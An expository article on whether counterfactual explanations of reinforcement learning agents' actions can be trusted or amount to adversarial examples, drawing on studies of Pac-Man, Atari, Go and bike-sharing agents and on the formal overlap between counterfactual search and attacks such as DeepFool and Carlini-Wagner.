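# Can counterfactual explanations of an agent's behaviour be trusted, or are they adversarial examples?

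## What does it mean to explain an agent's action by a counterfactual?

A counterfactual explanation of an agent's action names a change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. People often explain one another's conduct this way ("if the road had been clear, she would have driven straight on"), and researchers who try to make learned models understandable now do the same for software agents that play games, steer simulated cars or move rental bikes between stations. However, a computer search for such a change can also turn up an adversarial example, which flips the agent's choice by exploiting a weakness in its neural network. An onlooker learns little from an adversarial example about why the agent acted as it did, and it can be hard to distinguish by eye from a counterfactual explanation.

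*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which an agent does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner of the maze. Watching the agent does not show whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to identify the shortest path. The paper then presents a second image of the same moment, produced by a generative network, with the ghost removed. In that state the agent turns right and takes the short path. The paper concludes that the agent is "afraid of the ghost". In less psychological terms, the ghost's presence affects which direction the agent chooses.

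The Pac-Man agent acquired its behaviour by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. A state is the situation the environment is in. An observation is what the agent receives of that state, which may be incomplete. The Pac-Man agent, for example, receives the last four frames of the game, shrunk and converted to greyscale. Most papers on counterfactuals use "state" for both states and observations. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps a state s to an action a, so that π(s) = a. Some policies give a probability for each action instead. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it picks an action.

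### The search for a counterfactual state

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactual explanations into artificial intelligence, mainly to explain automated decisions about people. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, quote their standard example, in which a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to game-playing agents. In their Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but if one enemy is removed from the screen, it moves right instead. They wanted to help non-specialists judge whether an agent acts "for the right reasons".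 Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field.

Stated exactly, the task is a search. Call the situation to be explained the query state s, and the different action one asks about the target action a′. The counterfactual state s′ is then the solution to

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

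where d is some measure of the distance between two states. If the user has no particular alternative in mind, the condition weakens to π(s′) ≠ π(s), and any other action will do.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) runs the weaker version of this search in a small grid world where a taxi collects passengers. Each state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences in their numerical values plus the number of categorical values that differ. In one query state, the taxi is on the passenger's square and a well-trained policy picks the passenger up. If the taxi is moved one square or the passenger is placed somewhere else, each a change of distance 1, the policy drives off instead. Changing only the destination does not change the action. The decision to pick up therefore depends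 on where the taxi and the passenger are but not on the destination, as it should for a competent taxi. When the same search was run on an untrained policy, single changes led to arbitrary moves.

This is about as clear as a counterfactual explanation gets, because the four facts have names. Elashkin and Grumberg concede that the results may be harder to interpret when the facts are raw pixels. They also note that the user chooses how to divide a state into facts, and that a different division gives different distances and so different "nearest" states.

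Their method can check states outward from the query state one step at a time. Nobody can do that with images, because there are far too many of them. Other methods therefore turn the condition into a penalty. Wachter and colleagues, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, set out their method, minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output, and λ a number that sets how much a miss costs relative to a large change. A search of this sort can settle on an x′ that stays close to the original and never reaches the desired output. Somebody has to check.

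### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Validity is the result of that check. Feed N proposed counterfactual states to the policy, count the number N_T that really bring about the target action, and divide:

validity = N_T / N

Proximity measures how little the state has changed. For images, Huber and colleagues add up the absolute differences over all S colour values, each of which lies between 0 and 255, and rescale the total so that an untouched image scores 1:

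proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · S)

Sparsity ignores the size of the changes and counts how many values changed at all, which is what ‖·‖₀ stands for:

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S

(Some authors count the other way round, so that a low sparsity figure is the good one.)

Proximity and sparsity can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose that erasing a ghost alters 1 per cent of the colour values in a frame, by 128 units each. Proximity is then about 0.995 and sparsity 0.99. Suppose instead that the ghost stays and every colour value in the frame shifts by a single unit, which no viewer would notice. Proximity is then about 0.996 and sparsity is 0. The invisible change is smaller by the distance that proximity uses, so a search that minimises that distance will select it over the erasure whenever it flips the action.

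Distance raises another problem that is specific to agents. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that two states can have very similar features even though getting from one to the other would take many moves. A distance over pixels or features does not measure how many moves separate them.

A counterfactual is plausible to the extent that it looks like, or obeys the rules of, situations that can occur. There is no agreed formula for plausibility, so researchers write tests for the task at hand. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, study a policy that moves bikes between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. They count a counterfactual state as plausible if no station holds more bikes than its capacity, lends out more than its capacity, or has a shortage as large as its capacity. Of the states generated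 by one of the four methods they compared, 18 per cent broke these modest rules. Passing is only weak evidence that a state can occur, because a state with every station empty obeys all three rules but may never arise in the running scheme.

### Changed states, changed actions and changed policies

The explanations discussed so far change the state and hold the policy fixed. Researchers also use "counterfactual explanation" for two other things, which the adversarial problem affects differently.

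A counterfactual explanation can be a changed sequence of actions, together with the outcome it would have had. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask which alternative sequence, differing from the real one in at most k actions, would have led to the best result on average. Their example is a physician who wants to know which few decisions, taken differently, would have helped a patient who has not improved. Because chance also affects how a patient fares, they use a causal model to infer from the observed course what the chance events probably were, then replay the course under those same events with different actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for insulin doses, where an action is a quantity and not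 a choice from a list. They look for the sequence closest to the doses given that earns a higher total reward. In one simulated hour of treatment, the actual doses earned a reward of 12.8, and a slightly different series would have earned 13.7. The term is loose enough that *TalkToAgent* (2025) also applies it to the question of what would happen if a controller behaved more "aggressively" or more "conservatively".

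The other is a changed policy. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, fix a target level of performance, R_target, and search for the policy π that comes close to it while differing as little as possible from the original policy π₀:

minimise |J_π − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here J_π is the policy's expected total reward, D_KL measures how far the two policies' action probabilities diverge, and k sets the relative weight of the two terms. The answer shows what a somewhat better or worse version of the agent would do differently, but not what in the situation led this agent to act as it did.

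An adversarial example arises when a search is free to edit the input of a fixed network, and the search for a counterfactual state does exactly this. A search for a different action sequence never edits a state directly, since the environment determines what follows from each action. In the physician's case, there may not be a network to explain at all. A search for a different policy edits the network itself. Counterfactual action sequences and policies can mislead in other ways, for instance through a wrong causal model, but the concern about adversarial examples applies mainly to counterfactual states.

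### The worry about adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives an output that the alteration does not warrant. The well-known cases come from image classifiers. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) cites a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle, and Browne and Swift cite experiments in which altering one pixel was usually enough to make a network assign a wrong label. The search for such inputs closely resembles the search for counterfactuals, and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which the two are equivalent.

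Freiesleben explains why the search so often lands on such inputs using the data manifold, the small part of all possible inputs that resembles what a model receives in practice. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256 to the power of 784 forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The network has learned from a minute fraction of them and has to extrapolate everywhere else. Real images of different classes also tend to lie far apart. A search for the closest input that gets a different output will therefore probably stop at a kind of input the network has never seen, well short of any real member of the other class.

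It is hard to say where the manifold of realistic inputs lies for an agent. A classifier's training examples can stand in for realistic inputs, but Gajcin and Dusparic observe that reinforcement learning has no ready equivalent. The states an agent encounters depend partly on its own actions.

In the maze example, the search looks for a nearby frame in which the agent turns right. It might find one by deleting the ghost, or by leaving the ghost in place and adjusting scattered grey levels along the walls until the network's output changes. Both frames satisfy the definition, but only the one without the ghost helps answer the original question. A frame with the ghost removed and faint noise added elsewhere would be worse if the noise caused the turn, because a viewer would notice the missing ghost and wrongly credit it with the change.

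### Three senses of "trustworthy"

Whether one can trust a counterfactual explanation depends on what one wants from it, and there are three different things to want.

A counterfactual explanation may be faithful, meaning true of the model. At a minimum, this requires that the policy actually chooses a′ in s′. Elashkin and Grumberg guarantee this by querying the policy directly, and describe their explanations as having "100% fidelity". But an adversarial example also changes the action, so it passes the same test. People draw a broader conclusion from the Pac-Man images, that ghosts are a decision factor for this agent, meaning a feature whose change alters its action consistently across many situations. One pair of images cannot establish that. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between explaining a single action and explaining a recurring behaviour.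 Its example is an imagined music service that answers one query in ten with the same song, a pattern that clearly needs explaining even though no single choice of the song does.

A counterfactual is plausible if the agent could encounter the situation it describes, which is separate from whether it is true of the model. A frame from which a ghost has vanished may never occur in ordinary play, but the agent's response to it may still be good evidence about what the policy attends to. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include unreachable states to probe the policy's logic outside normal play. Such states are less useful for predicting the agent's future behaviour, because a policy can respond to impossible inputs in ways that never show up in practice.

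Finally, the explanation may leave a person with correct beliefs about the agent. Even an accurate and realistic explanation can fail to do this if people misread it or read too much into it. In Huber and colleagues' user study, counterfactual images helped participants work out which objects mattered to each Pac-Man agent, but did not help them choose the right agent for a given goal. People's preferences also don't reliably show which explanations help them. In the *ACTER* (2024) user study, participants preferred counterfactual explanations to simpler ones but were no better at diagnosing and correcting an agent's failures with them.

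## Is a counterfactual explanation the same thing as an adversarial example?

The same kind of search produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them the same kind of thing. Most of their arguments concern classifiers, whose outputs can be right or wrong, and those arguments must be revised before they apply to agents.

Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap from the start. DeepFool, an earlier attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and they called the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

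### Two objectives side by side

Their own search, to recall, minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

A standard attack by Carlini and Wagner, in the form that Pawelczyk and colleagues give, minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), with every value in x′ between 0 and 1

Both include the distance d, and c plays the same role as λ. The attack also limits the values of x′, and Wachter and colleagues did something similar in one experiment on diabetes risk, where they kept every variable within the range found in the training data.

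The formulas differ slightly in the remaining term, which penalises a wrong output. The squared term is zero only when the model's output equals y′, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. The attack's penalty ℓ is the amount by which the highest score exceeds the score of the attacker's chosen label, so it drops to zero as soon as that label has the highest score. If y′ is the score at which the decision changes, both penalties move the input to the same place. To explain or attack an agent, one replaces f with the scores its policy gives to actions, and y′ with the target action.

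The computation is the same as well. Both searches usually compute how the output changes with each input value and adjust the input step by step. Wachter and colleagues used a standard optimiser from neural network training, restarted it from several random points in case it got stuck, and raised λ until the output was close enough to the target. They saw it as an advantage that techniques from research on adversarial attacks would carry over directly.

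### When the two searches give the same answer

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out the match for a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the input values and the decision tips at f(x) = 0. Neural networks are not linear, but a linear score approximates them near a given input. Let s be the target score, m = s − f(x) the gap to close, and d the squared Euclidean distance. The counterfactual search then changes the input by

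δ = m·w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ)

and DeepFool changes it by

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

Both formulas change every input value in proportion to its weight. If the target score is 0, then m = −f(x), and the two differ only by the term 1/λ. The counterfactual search stops short of the tipping point by a fraction 1/(1 + λ‖w‖²) of the way, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as λ rises. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same answer when c = m/‖w‖². (The paper prints a finite value of λ for an exact match, but that value comes from a dropped factor in the algebra. The match is exact only in the limit, where the search lands on the target score.)

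Short of that limit, the paper gives an upper bound on the distance between a counterfactual x_CE and Carlini and Wagner's adversarial example x_AE. With λ placed as above and I for the identity matrix, it reads

‖x_CE − x_AE‖ ≤ ‖m(wwᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ − cI‖ · ‖w‖

The bound for DeepFool has −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. Both bounds are loose, because the matrix also covers directions in which neither solution moves the input. In practice, the counterfactual and the adversarial example tend to be closest to each other for inputs near the decision boundary.

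The paper also compares C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, with NAE, which produces "natural" adversarial examples. Both are designed to keep their results realistic. Each uses a generative network to compress the input into a short code, then searches for a nearby code that decodes to an input with a different output. If both use the same generative network and no feature has to stay fixed, their objectives are identical. Their results can still differ because each has its own search radius (r_C and r_NAE), but by no more than L(r_C + r_NAE), where L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch the distance between two codes. Requiring realism therefore does not separate explanations from attacks, since adversarial examples can look realistic too.

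The tests on real data used three standard tabular datasets: Adult (48,842 people, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants and bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 applications). For each record, the team generated counterfactuals and adversarial examples, then compared the rank order of the feature changes across methods, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical order. On Adult, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.95 between Wachter and colleagues' search and the two gradient-based attacks, and 0.90 to 0.98 between C-CHVAE and NAE. Pairs that mixed a gradient-based method with a generative one agreed less, at 0.63 to 0.86. None of the measured distances exceeded the bounds.

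The set-up favoured these high correlations. Every method used Euclidean distance and could change any feature, whereas people who design explanations often choose other distances and hold features such as age fixed. The experiments show that the algorithms produce similar outputs, but they do not establish whether the model's new labels for the altered records are wrong. For example, if DeepFool raises someone's education and working hours until the model predicts a high income, the prediction may well be correct.

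### How the distance decides the answer

An artificial example shows how much depends on d. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and in the query state left scores 1 higher than right. The gap is linear in the inputs. One input is a meaningful feature, such as how close a ghost is, and changing it by one unit narrows the gap by 1. The other inputs are 10,000 pixels, each of which narrows the gap by only 0.02 per unit of change. What is the smallest change that brings the policy to the point of turning right?

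| Distance minimised | Change in the feature | Change in each pixel | Share of the flip due to pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) | 0.2 | 0.004 | 80% |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Under Euclidean distance, the squared weights add up to 1 + 10,000 × 0.0004 = 5, so the smallest change that closes the gap moves each input by a fifth of its weight. The feature closes 0.2 of the gap, and the 10,000 pixels together close the remaining 0.8, though each contributes almost nothing. This change has a length of about 0.45, compared with 1 for moving the feature alone. Under L1 distance, the spread-out change is the longer of the two, with a length of 40.2 compared with 1.

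The same policy in the same state can thus yield either a clean explanation or something close to an adversarial example, depending on a choice the user makes before the search begins. The Euclidean answer falls between the two, because it needs both the feature change and the pixel changes to flip the action. Left is still ahead by 0.8 with the feature change alone, and by 0.2 with the pixel changes alone.

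Wachter and colleagues recommend a version of L1 because it tends to change few variables, and they divide each change by how much that variable typically varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, the median distance of its values from their median. They compare distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they looked for changes that would lower the prediction to the average. Plain Euclidean distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. The weighted L1 distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

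L1 doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because it selects whichever input closes the gap with the smallest change, whether or not that input is meaningful. If a single pixel in the example had a weight of 1.1, the smallest L1 change would move that pixel by 0.91 and leave the feature unchanged. The result also depends on units. If the feature were measured in units a hundredth of the size, its weight would fall to 0.01, below that of every pixel. Dividing each input's change by its typical variation helps with units, but not with a pixel on which the network relies too heavily.

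The model matters as much as the distance measure. If training had reduced the pixel weights from 0.02 to 0.002, the feature would supply 96 per cent of the flip even under Euclidean distance. This is consistent with *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), which concludes from earlier work that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the model resists adversarial examples. The paper's own method trains classifiers on counterfactuals generated during training. This cut the implausibility of the resulting explanations by up to 90 per cent and also made the models more robust.

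Image networks without such training resemble the original example in having many inputs that each matter a little. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) accordingly says that standard gradient-based counterfactuals for images tend to be adversarial examples. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) makes the same criticism of minimal-distance search in general. It lists seven further requirements that researchers have added in response, including that a counterfactual should not lie where the classes overlap.

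### Freiesleben's two criteria

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, even though the same search can find both. An image classifier that gave the correct label to every image that has one would still have counterfactuals. For example, the nearest image to a handwritten 3 that it labels 9 would be a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9. But nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples.

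His definitions differ in two respects. A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input x, whereas an adversarial example may lie anywhere within a chosen distance ε of x. The model's output for an adversarial example must also differ from the true label, while the new output for a counterfactual may be right or wrong.

Freiesleben requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input because needless changes look like causes. Suppose a higher income would have won someone a loan, but the bank shows her an approved application with both a higher income and a different gender. She will conclude that gender played a part even if the model ignores it. Freiesleben considers this criterion the less important of the two, and it does little to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because an attacker can use the nearest misclassified input,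 which satisfies both definitions.

The true label is a more useful criterion, but it does not separate helpful changes from unhelpful ones. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is an attack, since her finances are the same as before, but it is also a good explanation, because it reveals that the model uses the number of pets. He accepts that misclassified counterfactuals can expose bugs and give people grounds to contest a decision. An explanation can also mislead when the model's output is correct. If a ghost is removed from a Pac-Man frame but added noise causes the agent to turn, the new action may be sensible and the explanation still misleading. The true label can show whether the model is right about the changed input, but not what made the output change.

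Altmeyer and colleagues separate adversarial examples from explanations without judging each one. They save intermediate steps of a counterfactual search, from before the model confidently predicts the target label, and train on them as adversarial examples. They use only the finished results as explanations. This is convenient for training, but it assumes that small changes are insignificant. In a maze, a ghost moving one square closer can be a small change that gives the agent a good reason to turn round.

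### Browne and Swift on meaning

Browne and Swift hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference lies in what the changed values mean to a person. For example, an applicant understands what a higher income would mean, but nobody can learn from the redness of one pixel why a network labelled a photograph "building".

Browne and Swift reach this view by rejecting two explanations that Wachter and colleagues had offered. The first was that research on attacks uses unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables. Browne and Swift reply that a one-pixel attack is as sparse as possible and still explains nothing. The second was that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images and so do not describe a possible world. But people have printed such images, photographed them with poor cameras and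 still fooled the network.

If meaning is missing, one remedy is to look for it inside the network. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation which says that the label would have been "car" if an internal unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that few units respond to only one kind of thing. Researchers have found one, for example, that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben objects, first, that attacks also exist on tables of named features, where the attacker alters whatever an expert would consider irrelevant, and second, that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without naming any features. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because Browne and Swift already allow that a counterfactual about race explains a hiring decision even if it also discredits the decision, and they could treat the extra pets the same way. The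 second objection shows that the meaning has to belong to the change as a whole, since a ghost's disappearance consists of many altered pixels that mean nothing individually.

Even when every input is meaningful, a counterfactual may explain little. Suppose a robot's policy reads forty joint angles and changes its action when every angle shifts by a hundredth of a degree. An engineer knows what each input means but still learns very little about why the robot acted as it did. Browne and Swift are right that an explanation needs a change people can understand, but such a change may still contribute little to the switch in action.

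### Why actions have no true label

Freiesleben's main criterion is hard to apply to an agent because it relies on true labels, and an action such as "left" is not a true or false description of a maze. A handwritten digit, by contrast, is a 3 whatever the network outputs. Browne and Swift raise a related problem about loans and bail, where the decision itself determines what happens and there is no independent fact to check it against. Freiesleben concedes that true labels can be hard to obtain or unknown. He also notes that unrealistic inputs may not have one, and under his definition such inputs cannot be adversarial examples.

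The obvious replacement is the optimal action in the changed state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly afterwards. A nearby state s′ that changes the agent's action would then count as adversarial if

Q*(s′, π(s′)) < maxₐ Q*(s′, a)

that is, if some other action would have been better. In a small grid world one can calculate Q*. In most environments nobody knows it.

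Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, faced this problem with the board game Go, in which the best programs play better than any human who might judge them. They used a stronger program as an "examiner", which simulated 800 continuations before evaluating a position, whereas KataGo, one of the agents they attacked, simulated 50. Because the examiner could also blunder in the altered position, they made it re-evaluate the move it had rated best before the alteration. They then searched for positions in which adding one or two stones led the agent to a clearly losing move, and found them for KataGo in 58 per cent of the games they tried. Amateur players confirmed that the move was obviously inferior in 90 per cent of the examples they checked.

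Lan and colleagues required more than a changed move, because a Go position often has several best moves. The examiner's estimate also had to fall by a set amount. This test is sensible for finding blunders, but it misses other exploits. Suppose Pac-Man stands midway between two identical pills with no ghost nearby, and faint noise along the walls switches its choice from left to right. Both actions are optimal, so the test does not flag the change. Yet the noise flipped the action as in any adversarial example, and a viewer learns nothing from it about the agent's reasons.

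The optimality test also misclassifies states when the agent plays badly. In Pac-Man, ghosts turn blue and become edible for a short time. An agent that never learned this might flee from blue ghosts too. In the query state, it turns right towards a pill. If a blue ghost is added to the right-hand corridor, it turns left, although the best action would be to go right and eat the ghost. The test would count the changed state as adversarial, but that state shows that blue ghosts affect this agent's decisions, which a developer needs to know. The reverse error occurs if noise happens to push a poor agent into the optimal action, because the test then doesn't count the changed state as adversarial.

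### Changes that leave the situation as it was

Another substitute does not need optimal actions. If Pac-Man, the ghosts, the walls and the pills are all where they were and only some grey levels differ, the agent has no reason in the game to act differently, so any flip in its action counts as adversarial. This rule correctly classifies the noise between the two pills as adversarial and the blue ghost as not adversarial, since the ghost's arrival changes the situation.

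However, someone must decide which changes leave the situation the same. They can't rely on how small the change to the image is, because shifting a ghost by a few pixels in one of the Pac-Man agent's four frames can alter the direction the ghost appears to be moving.

The difficulty is even clearer in Go, because every added stone is visible and changes the position. Lan and colleagues treat two positions as equivalent if the same player is to move and the examiner gives them nearly the same chance of winning. Each added stone must also be "meaningless", which they define as changing that chance no more than passing the turn would. But two positions can offer the same chance of winning and still call for different moves. The method therefore still needs a separate check that the agent's new move is bad, and that check again depends on optimality.

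Freiesleben suggests defining the irrelevant changes causally, so that an adversarial example is a small modification to features that have no causal bearing on the correct answer but still influence the output. He warns that this requires at least part of a causal model, which is hard to obtain and may not suit pixels. This is easier for agents that act in a simulator, because its program fixes what affects what. But the program determines only what should matter to a good player. Suppose an agent has learned to turn left whenever the score display passes 1,000. The display has no effect on the ghosts or the pills, so changing the agent's action by altering the display would count as adversarial, even though a developer would want to know that the agent relies on it.

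Mixed changes make the rule fail in the opposite direction. When a frame loses its ghost and gains some noise, the situation has changed, so the frame passes as a legitimate counterfactual even if the noise caused the turn. The Euclidean answer in the worked example also passes because the ghost has come slightly closer, even though the pixels account for four-fifths of the flip.

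## How easily do unnatural changes flip a learned policy, and do they reveal real reasons?

Agents that play a game well can fail after very small changes to their input. Some of these changes are invisible to people, and others are visible but should make the game easier. The more such changes there are, the more likely a search for the nearest counterfactual is to return one. But a few unnatural changes have also revealed that an agent was relying on something that was not apparent from its ordinary play.

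### Invisible changes to the image

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried adversarial examples over from image classifiers to game-playing agents. They trained agents on four Atari games with three learning methods, then altered each frame before the policy received it. Their basic attack moves every input value up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the policy's preferred action less likely:

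η = ε · sign(∇ₛJ)

Here η is the change to the frame, J is a loss that rises as the preferred action becomes less likely, and ∇ₛJ is its gradient with respect to the input. The input values ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, since its smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Changes computed on one agent also harmed other agents trained on the same game, though usually less.

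Some attacks alter very few pixels instead. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) significantly degraded all four fully trained policies they tested on Breakout by altering 0.01 per cent of the input. That is about one pixel in the usual 84-by-84 frame, as in the one-pixel attacks on image classifiers.

Both papers measure the score lost over whole games. Losses this large mean the changes flip many actions, but a change of this size might not flip the action in every frame.

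### Changes to the game itself

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed the game state in Amidar without otherwise altering the image. The player in Amidar scores by travelling along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They compared three sets of states: those the agent visits when following its own policy, those some other policy would reach from the same start, and valid game states that no policy can reach from that start.

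They put the agent in states it could visit but normally doesn't by letting it take over partway through a game from a person or another agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions. They rebuilt the game to create unreachable states, and before play began they removed or shifted enemies, added a segment, filled in up to four of the 88 segments, or moved the player's starting position. They chose these edits at random and did not search for ones that would hurt the agent.

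With one segment already filled in, the agent was slightly closer to finishing the level but collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. After the most damaging edits, it mostly stood still. It estimated future reward roughly correctly in normal play but overestimated it in both other sets of states, with the largest errors in the unreachable ones.

An edit might simply make the game harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each edited version. These agents earned 77 per cent of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90 per cent with random starting positions, which shows that an agent can play both versions well. But the new agent earned only 14 per cent with enemies removed, so a poor score on that version is weaker evidence against the original agent. Narrow experience explains part of the fragility, since an agent that began each training game with 50 random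 actions earned almost twice as much as the standard agent in the unreachable states.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, went further and tested agents on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They took agents trained on 200 million frames of standard Atari games and altered the game's memory during play. The table gives typical scores before and after some of these changes for three common training methods, DQN, PPO and IMPALA.

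| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | Agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
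| Space Invaders | Shields shift by one pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The agents did not fail on every change, and the same change could severely lower one agent's score and raise another's. But even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also gave to people. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Practice probably accounts for some of that gain, since everyone played the altered version last, but it can hardly explain why the agents did so much worse on the same changes.

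More recent work has found the same pattern. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games from scratch with rules that can be edited directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games scored lower on most of the modified ones, including simplified ones. The researchers warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, which makes a lower score ambiguous. In Kangaroo, for example, punching monkeys earns points, so removing them takes away a source of score. But the player also earns points by reaching her joey, so the agents' score of 0 means that they did not reach the joey even with nothing in the way.

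In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels ignored colour changes, as expected, but many still failed when the objects behaved differently. Policies built partly from explicit rules may do better. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports only small losses for such policies on a simplified Kangaroo and gains on a simplified Seaquest.

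However, a collapse after a visible change can have two explanations. If an agent stops climbing once the monkeys are gone, the monkeys may have been a reason for its earlier moves, or the agent may never have seen a screen without them and now be acting more or less arbitrarily. Witty and colleagues found signs of the second in Amidar, where the agent did worst in states that its network represented as least like those it saw in training.

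Pong is a clearer case. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents learn to use it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, mark the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could conclude that the agent follows the ball. But when the opponent stops following the ball, the agent starts missing the ball. This change is unnatural, because no opponent in the standard game behaves this way, but it reveals that the height of the opponent's paddle is a real reason for the agent's ordinary moves.

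### Why the nearest counterfactual is usually unreadable

An invisible change to every pixel can count as smaller than erasing a ghost, as the first section noted, and Huang and colleagues' results show how wide the gap can be. With four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, their agents had 28,224 input values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest attack above changes each value by 0.001. Erasing a ghost might change 1 per cent of the values by 0.5. The two changes then have these sizes:

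| Distance | Invisible change | Erased ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.17 | 8.4 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 28 | 141 |

The invisible change is 50 times smaller by the first measure and 5 times smaller by the second, so a search will usually find something like it. Making the agent choose a particular target action may take a larger change than making it abandon its preferred one, but the gap here is large enough to allow for that.

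The search sometimes finds a change that people can interpret. When Huang and colleagues limited the sum of absolute pixel changes in a frame of Pong, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Pong never has two balls, but a viewer can at least see that the agent responds to things that look like a ball.

A tiny change can also flip an action without exploiting a flaw. If two actions are almost equally good, even an excellent policy should switch between them after a small change. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) gives a numerical example. Suppose that action 1 is worth 0.01 and action 2 is worth 0 in one state, while in another state one unit away they are worth 0.8 and 1. Any linear function that gets all four values right must switch from action 1 to action 2 within 0.05 units of the first state.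 Assigning the actions values of 0.8 and 0.7 in the first state would prevent this switch, but it would overstate the value of action 1 by a factor of 80.

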